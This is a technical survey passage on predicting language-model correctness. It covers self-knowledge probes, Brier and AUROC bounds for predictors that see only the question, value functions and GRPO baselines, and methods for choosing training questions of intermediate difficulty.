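Researchers often describe successful probes as evidence that a model knows something about its own abilities. Xiao and colleagues tested that idea by asking whether a model predicts its own success better than another model does. Using the question-only prompt described earlier, they fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict both their own and each other's success on MMLU questions.

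When the target was Llama3-70B, Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. The researchers conclude that models have little or no special knowledge of their own correctness. But these two percentages are weak evidence by themselves, because Llama3-70B answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "yes" would score about as well.

AUROC is more informative because always answering "yes" would score only 0.5. The study reports it for three pairs of models, each trained to predict itself and its partner. (Qwen2.5-7B appears in two pairs, with separate training runs.)

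| Target model | Predicted by itself | Predicted by its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 (Llama3-70B) |
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.753 (Qwen2.5-72B) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.730 | 0.737 (Llama3.1-8B) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.728 | 0.703 (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.719 | 0.751 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.756 | 0.714 (Qwen2.5-7B) |

Models predicted themselves better than their partners did in three rows and worse in the other three. Some models are better predictors than others, which obscures any effect of self-knowledge. Averaging each column removes this problem, because every model in a pair predicts once in each column. The averages are 0.741 for self-prediction and 0.732 for prediction by the partner. The difference of 0.009 is about as large as the random error in a single AUROC with about 3,500 test questions. The data are therefore consistent with no self-knowledge or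 a very small amount, and they make a large advantage unlikely in this setting.

When the predictors were given the response, their general ability mattered much more. Qwen2.5-72B then predicted Llama3-70B's success with an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.788 when Llama predicted its own. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen being able to answer more of the questions correctly.

The probe studies don't contradict this, because they test a different claim. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared a model's activations with an embedding of the question and with the model's stated confidence, but didn't test whether another large language model's activations would predict success equally well. A different model would probably also represent Darwin as better known than an obscure wrestler. The probe's advantage could therefore come from information that large models share, such as how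 famous a person is, rather than from anything unique to the target model.

The probe beat the assessor only on unfamiliar kinds of question, and was usually slightly worse on familiar trivia. The comparison of self-prediction with prediction by a partner, however, used MMLU questions for both training and testing, so it can't show whether self-knowledge helps a predictor generalize to new material.

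Lugoloobi and colleagues use "model-specific" in another sense. They show that what is hard for a model differs from what is hard for people, and that probes can learn this difference from the model's own results. An assessor trained on those results is also model-specific in this sense, although it has no access to the model's activations.

Self-knowledge can add little in any case, because different models find many of the same questions hard. If two models each failed 20 of 100 questions, and 15 of the failures were the same, someone who knew only which questions the second model failed could predict the first model's success with an AUROC of 0.84, which is higher than any figure in the table above. Private information about the first model could improve the prediction only on the ten questions where the models' results differ.

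The design of the fine-tuning experiment may also put the predictor at a disadvantage. The predictor's prompt asks whether a named model will succeed, whereas a probe reads the activations of a model that is about to answer. If a model only starts to retrieve the answer when asked for it, the predictor's activations may lack information that is available to the probe. Fine-tuning could teach the predictor to retrieve the answer anyway, but the training doesn't require it to.

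A more direct test would give two models the same questions, save both sets of activations, and train four probes, so that each model's activations are used to predict its own success and the other's. Neither probe study reports this comparison. If each model's activations predicted its own results better than the other model's activations did, especially on questions that only one of the two gets right, that would be good evidence of private information. If they didn't, a developer could use an open model's activations to predict a closed model's success, provided they had enough graded answers from the closed model to train the probe.

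## What a score gains from seeing the answer

If a target model's answers to a question vary, part of the outcome is still undecided when a question-only predictor makes its prediction. This limits the predictor's accuracy, but not that of verifiers, judges or other scores that receive the finished answer.

### The limit on question-only predictions

Let c(x, y) be 1 if y is a correct answer to question x, and 0 otherwise. A verifier estimates c(x, y) for one particular answer. A question-only predictor estimates its average over all the answers the target model might give:

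p(x) = Σ_y π(y | x) c(x, y)

π(y | x) is again the probability that the model gives answer y. If the model gets the Everest question right 60% of the time, then p = 0.6.

Suppose the predictor returns s for this question. The squared error is (1 − s)² if the answer turns out right and s² if it turns out wrong, so the expected error is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (s − p)² is the predictor's error, which is zero when s = p. The term p(1 − p) depends only on the target model. The expected Brier score of a question-only predictor, averaged over many questions, therefore can't be lower than E[p(1 − p)]. For the Everest question alone, the minimum is 0.24.

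The formula also shows that a predictor gets its best expected score only by reporting the true probability. Statisticians call a measure with this property a *strictly proper scoring rule*, and *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses this term for the Brier score.

If the target model always gives the same answer to a question, p is either 0 or 1 and the limit is 0. The answer then adds nothing that someone couldn't in principle work out from the question and the model, though doing so may take as much computation as running the model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues turned off the randomness in their target models, yet their probes still made many errors. Chance in the models' answers can't explain those errors, so the probes must have lacked the relevant information or failed to use it.

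A predictor's features can limit its score more than the model's randomness does. Suppose an assessor can't distinguish five questions that the model always gets right from five that it always gets wrong. Its best prediction for all ten is 0.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The limit from the model's randomness is 0, because the model is either always right or always wrong on each question.

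Now suppose that a target model has p = 0.9 on half of the questions and p = 0.3 on the other half. The best possible Brier score is

(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7)/2 = 0.15

A predictor given only the model's overall accuracy, 60%, would have an error of 0.24. Information about the question can remove at most 0.09 of this error, and removing the remaining 0.15 requires information about the answer.

The best possible AUROC follows from the same numbers. A randomly drawn right answer belongs to an easy question with probability 0.75, and a randomly drawn wrong answer belongs to a hard question with probability 0.875. The predictor ranks the pair correctly if both are true, and gives both answers the same score, which counts as half, if they belong to equally hard questions:

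0.75 × 0.875 + ½(0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.875) ≈ 0.81

An AUROC of 0.81 is the highest a question-only predictor could reach on these questions. But the predictor still couldn't help choose between two answers to the same question, because it would give both the same score, either 0.9 or 0.3. If the model wrote two answers to every question, choosing between them with this predictor would leave accuracy at 60%, while a perfect verifier would raise it to 75%.

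### Ranking within a question and across questions

A preference score can have the opposite strengths, separating right from wrong answers to the same question but not across questions. Suppose a reward model scores right answers to easy questions 1 and wrong ones 0, but scores right answers to hard questions 4 and wrong ones 3. Training on preferences allows this because it doesn't determine the constant added to each question's scores. The table compares this invented score with the best question-only predictor and a perfect verifier.

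| | Share of all answers | Question-only predictor | Preference score | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, right answer | 45% | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Easy question, wrong answer | 5% | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard question, right answer | 15% | 0.3 | 4 | 1 |
| Hard question, wrong answer | 35% | 0.3 | 3 | 0 |
| AUROC within each question | | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| AUROC with all answers pooled | | 0.81 | 0.34 | 1 |

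When only one of two answers to the same question is right, it always gets the higher preference score. But the score's pooled AUROC is worse than guessing, because even a wrong answer to a hard question scores higher than a right answer to an easy one. If a developer showed users only the answers that scored above 2, users would see all the answers to hard questions, of which 30% are right, and none of the answers to easy questions, of which 90% are right.

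A single AUROC can thus hide what a score is good for. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives a similar example with two questions and ten responses to each. The score's AUROC is 0.9 overall but 0.5 within each question. The paper therefore reports two measures. One is the average AUROC within questions that have both right and wrong responses. The other is how often the scores correctly rank pairs of questions on which the model's accuracy differs.

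*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) uses a related within-question measure. It pairs a right and a wrong response to the same question and reports the share of pairs in which the right one has the higher confidence. This measure suits the paper's method, which uses confidence scores to weight the votes of several answers to one question. If a score reflected only the question's difficulty, every vote would have the same weight.

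### Adding the answer in two steps

Xiao and colleagues measured how much the answer contributes by giving different inputs to otherwise similar predictors, all fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B. The target model was Llama 3.1 8B. One predictor received only the MMLU question, another also received the letter of the option the target model chose, and a third received the target model's full response.

The researchers trained a *specific* predictor on this target model's record alone and a *general* one on the records of eight models, including the target. The table shows how often each predictor's yes-or-no predictions were right, and its AUROC.

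| Input | Specific, accuracy | Specific, AUROC | General, accuracy | General, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 70.4% | 0.735 | 72.0% | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 74.5% | 0.810 | 78.9% | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 79.2% | 0.857 | 82.0% | 0.890 |

A predictor that sees the chosen option can use its own knowledge of the subject to judge whether that option is correct, without having to rely on how often the target model succeeds on similar questions. Seeing the option raised accuracy by 4.1 points for the specific predictor and 6.9 for the general one.

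The full response added another 4.7 and 3.1 points. Xiao and colleagues attribute this gain to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and a plain "4". But the responses averaged 198 tokens and often included intermediate steps, so the predictors may also have checked the reasoning.

Much of the general predictor's advantage may come from longer training, since it trained on eight models' records while each specific predictor trained on one model's. When the researchers trained both for as long as it helped, the specific predictor's accuracy rose to 82.2% and the general one's to 84.5%. The smaller remaining gap suggests that records from other models do help, perhaps because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

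The general predictor's prompt also includes the target model's name. The researchers tested removing the name in the version that receives the chosen option, so that the predictor couldn't identify the target model from its writing style. Accuracy fell 2.6 points (78.9% to 76.3%), but AUROC barely changed (0.852 to 0.847). A predictor that can check the answer evidently needs little information about which model wrote it. The name should matter more for a question-only predictor, because without it a strong model and a weak one would get the same prediction on every question.

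When given the response, the general predictor also transferred well to models it wasn't trained on. For Phi-3-mini, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on that model's own record. For Qwen3-32B, the two predictors were about equal.

Transfer from MMLU to TriviaQA was harder. The general predictor ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a predictor trained on that dataset (0.896 against 0.895), but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Adjusting them with 5% of the TriviaQA data also raised accuracy from 82.8% to 84.4%, the same as the predictor trained on TriviaQA. Training on both datasets improved accuracy and AUROC on each but slightly worsened calibration on TriviaQA.

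In the ADeLe experiments, the embedding-based predictors that saw only the question did no better than guessing on new benchmarks. One likely reason for the difference is that knowing whether an answer is true remains useful on new material, while a record of the topics a model handles well may not. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the two studies used different models and datasets.

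Xiao and colleagues also measured the share of answers a system could give if it withheld the doubtful ones and allowed at most 5% of the rest to be wrong. For Llama3-70B, the general predictor raised this share by 30.0 percentage points over the model's own confidence and by 10.8 points over a specific predictor. The first gain is larger partly because the model's own confidence was a weak baseline, with an AUROC of only 0.584 on its MMLU answers. The target model has to write every answer before the predictor can withhold it, so withholding answers protects users from errors but doesn't save computation.

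### A reward and a correctness judgement from the same model

Pooling results across questions can also make a reward seem more closely related to correctness than it is within each question. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes training a small student model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to write answers that a stronger teacher model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, would mistake for its own. The reward was the log of the probability that the teacher assigned to having written the answer. The student received no correct answers during training.

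The researchers then asked the same teacher whether each of the student's answers was correct. They compared the log probability the teacher gave to "correct" with the reward, both across all answers and among answers to the same question.

| | CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | GSM8K (mathematics) | KodCode (programming) | Spider (database queries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in reward explained by judgement, all answers | 31% | 41% | 63% | 77% |
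| The same, within questions | 5% | 29% | 34% | 53% |
| Reward's AUROC for correctness, all answers | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Judgement's AUROC for correctness, all answers | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Questions where right answers had the higher average reward | 71.4% | 83.0% | 78.1% | 89.5% |

(The last row comes from one training run and covers only questions with both right and wrong answers. The others are averages over three runs.)

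On CommonsenseQA, most of the overlap between the reward and the judgement disappears when only answers to the same question are compared. The two scores tended to be high on the same questions, but they were much less consistent in how they ranked the answers to each question. Some decline is expected, because answers to the same question differ less, so random variation in the scores matters more. But the student trained with GRPO, which compares answers only within a question, so the pooled figure of 31% overstates how closely its training followed the teacher's judgement of correctness.

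Even a weak link within questions was enough to raise the student's accuracy on new CommonsenseQA questions from 57.9% to 70.3%, close to the 71.7% it reached when the teacher's correctness judgement was the reward. Accuracy also rose by 13.0 points in mathematics, 5.4 in programming and 11.9 on database queries.

The reward could also rise for the wrong reasons. Between the first and second pass through the Spider questions, the average probability that the teacher would have written the student's wrong answers rose from 0.36–0.40 to 0.47–0.49, while for right answers it stayed near 0.95. In a single run with GPT-5 Mini as the teacher, the student's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 22.7 points because the student began writing answers in a format the checking program rejected.

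### Value functions as question-only predictors

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the question-only predictor. A *value function* gives the expected reward from a given starting point. If that point is the question, before the model has written anything, the value is

V(x) = Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y)

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, V(x) equals p(x). *V₀* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes outcome reward models, which estimate the reward after the answer exists, from value functions, which predict it beforehand.

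Training methods use the value as a baseline. They strengthen an answer in proportion to r(x, y) − V(x), the amount by which it did better or worse than expected, rather than in proportion to its reward alone. For a question with p = 0.9, a right answer counts as +0.1 and a wrong one as −0.9. With p = 0.3, they count as +0.7 and −0.3, so a rare success on a hard question has a large effect.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average direction of training. Each answer's score multiplies ∇log π(y | x), the change in the model's weights that makes that answer more likely. The average of this term over the model's own answers is

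Σ_y π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = Σ_y ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Any number that depends only on the question therefore drops out on average. A good baseline still helps because it makes individual updates less noisy.

Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train a separate value model, which is often as large as the model being trained and needs constant updating as that model changes. GRPO has no value model. It instead compares the answers within a group and uses their average reward in place of V(x), as *MaPP* (2026) describes. This average estimates p(x) from G samples, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/G), which is about 0.17 for the Everest question and a group of eight.

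Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the value without sampling answers to the question or retraining the predictor for each new version of the model. Their predictor, also called V₀, receives the new question along with 256 other questions and the current model's results on them. The generic assessor described earlier similarly identified a new model by its results on 100 reference questions.

Part of V₀'s training uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but on pairs of questions instead of pairs of answers. For a given target model, V₀ has to score the question the model gets right higher than the one it gets wrong. This leaves an undetermined constant in the scores for each target model, just as preference training leaves one for each question, so the researchers added a loss on the predicted probabilities to determine it.

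V₀ was tested on successive versions of three models during training. A version counted as succeeding on a question if it got more than about half of ten attempts right. The table shows AUROCs.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value model, familiar questions | 0.840 | 0.898 | 0.830 |
| Ordinary value model, new questions | 0.560 | 0.512 | 0.527 |
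| V₀, new questions | 0.710 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| Reward model given only the question | 0.539 | 0.629 | 0.693 |

The ordinary value model did well on questions from its training but was close to guessing on new ones, so it had probably memorised which questions were easy. V₀ kept some of its accuracy on the new questions. The last row shows how well a 72-billion-parameter reward model for mathematics scored the familiar questions without seeing answers. It did much worse than the ordinary value model for all three target models, which is unsurprising, since it had no information about the target model and had always been given an answer to score in training.

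V₀'s predictions are too rough to replace sampling altogether. On new questions, their mean squared difference from the success rate over ten attempts was 0.138 to 0.165. Random variation in the ten attempts accounts for at most 0.025 of that, so the predictor's typical error was at least 0.33. Estimating the success rate from eight sampled answers has a standard error of at most 0.18. *V₀.₅* (2026) combines V₀'s prediction with the results of a few sampled answers.

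### Why questions with near-certain outcomes teach little

Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, use the term *silent group* for the case described earlier, in which every answer gets the same reward and GRPO has nothing to learn from. With independent answers and a reward of 0 or 1, the chance of avoiding one is

U(p) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Chance of success, p | Groups of eight with both right and wrong answers | Variance of the reward, p(1 − p) |
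|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 94% | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 57% | 0.09 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 34% | 0.05 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 8% | 0.01 |

GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so the squared advantages have the same sum in every mixed group, whether it has one right answer or four. Therefore, p affects how often a question provides a signal, but not the total size of the signal when it does.

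The last column is also the limit on the Brier score given at the start of this section. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) points out that this variance is greatest near a 50% success rate. The questions that are hardest for a question-only predictor are therefore the ones that most often give the model something to learn. A predictor can find these questions, but determining which answers to reinforce requires a score that takes the answers into account.

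Silent groups can be very common. In the experiments with the student and teacher, a program that checked correctness gave every answer the same reward in 74% to 93% of groups of four. If every question had a success rate of p = 0.6, only about 16% of groups would be silent, so most questions must have had success rates close to 0 or 1. The teacher's graded reward left at most 1.1% of groups with identical scores. In programming, it even distinguished between wrong programs for the same task, giving the higher reward to the one that passed more tests in 61.8% of pairs.

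Skipping every question with a low p would also exclude the problems that are most useful for the model to learn. An alternative is to sample more answers to them, since at p = 0.05, 32 answers include at least one success about 81% of the time. Zhang and colleagues used V₀ to decide how many answers to sample for each question. They reported an improvement of about 2% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with allocating samples without V₀.

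### Predicting which questions to train on

To avoid silent groups, a developer has to estimate p before generating the full group of answers to a question. The most direct way is to sample a few answers first. *SPEED-RL* (2025) generates four to eight answers per question, then completes the group only for questions that look useful. The model being trained still has to generate answers to the questions that are dropped.

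Using past results to choose questions takes less compute. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) introduces MoPPS, which keeps a running estimate of each question's success rate and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. At each step, it draws a plausible rate for every question from these estimates and picks the questions with rates closest to 0.5. In *Prompt replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) reuse questions that recently had a success rate near 0.5 and have the model write new answers each time. They found fewer silent groups and faster early gains in accuracy.

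Records of individual questions can't help with questions the model hasn't tried, and they become outdated as the model improves. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) therefore trains one small predictor for all questions, so results on some questions inform the estimates for others.

In *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025) also train a value model for this purpose. *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the procedure. At each step, the value model scores several times as many questions as the batch needs, and the trainer keeps those closest to the target success rate. The model being trained answers them, and the trainer uses the results to update both models. Across several models and datasets, Gao, Kim and colleagues found that questions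 with a success rate of about 50% were the most efficient for training.

Before training, when the larger model has no results yet, Sha and colleagues have a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, answer every question 16 times. They use its success rate as the initial estimate for the larger model. Because the two models differ, they give this estimate the weight of only about four observations, so later results from the larger model soon outweigh it.

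Their method also distinguishes a question known to have p = 0.5 from one whose difficulty is unknown. If p is known to be 0.5, a group of eight answers will be mixed 99% of the time. If every value of p is equally likely, the average chance falls to 78%, because p may well be close to 0 or 1. If the smaller model got 8 of its 16 answers right, the method estimates the chance at about 89%. The method ranks questions by this average rather than by how close the estimated p is to 0.5.

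The table shows results for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 250 competition problems, averaged over three runs. DAPO discards silent groups after sampling and generates more until the batch is full.

| Method | Silent groups in first ten steps | Answers generated per step | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 38% | 64 | 54.5% |
| MoPPS | 43% | 64 | 56.1% |
| ThinkPrior | 14% | 64 | 56.1% |
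| DAPO | 36% | about 138 | 60.5% |
| ThinkPrior with DAPO | 16% | about 123 | 60.5% |

MoPPS had no advantage in the first ten steps, when it had little history. In a larger comparison with 16 runs of each version, starting from the smaller model's results cut early silent groups by 55% compared with starting from no information. Final accuracy was about the same, so fewer silent groups didn't clearly produce a better model.

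The clearest benefit was that DAPO generated 10.6% fewer answers, or about 875 fewer per run. But the smaller model first had to generate 4,000 answers. Each of these takes less compute, and a developer can reuse them, but generating them may take more compute than a single run saves.

Another reason for caution is that Sha and colleagues' main comparison uses Qwen2.5-Math. Baroian and Berger warn against testing GRPO methods only on this model, because it can improve even with spurious rewards. Sha and colleagues also ran tests on two other Qwen models.

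*HeaPA* (2026) separately tests choosing questions of intermediate difficulty. Training on a large set of maths problems with its version of Prompt Curriculum Learning gave an average accuracy of 50.3%, substantially better than ordinary GRPO. Adding new variants of questions during training brought gains beyond those from choosing among existing questions.

Choosing only by difficulty can also distort what the model practises. *Manifold Bandits* warns that success rates then determine the mix of topics as a side effect. For instance, if p is close to 0.5 on most geometry problems and close to 0 on most algebra problems, the trainer will keep choosing geometry, even if the predictions of p are perfect.
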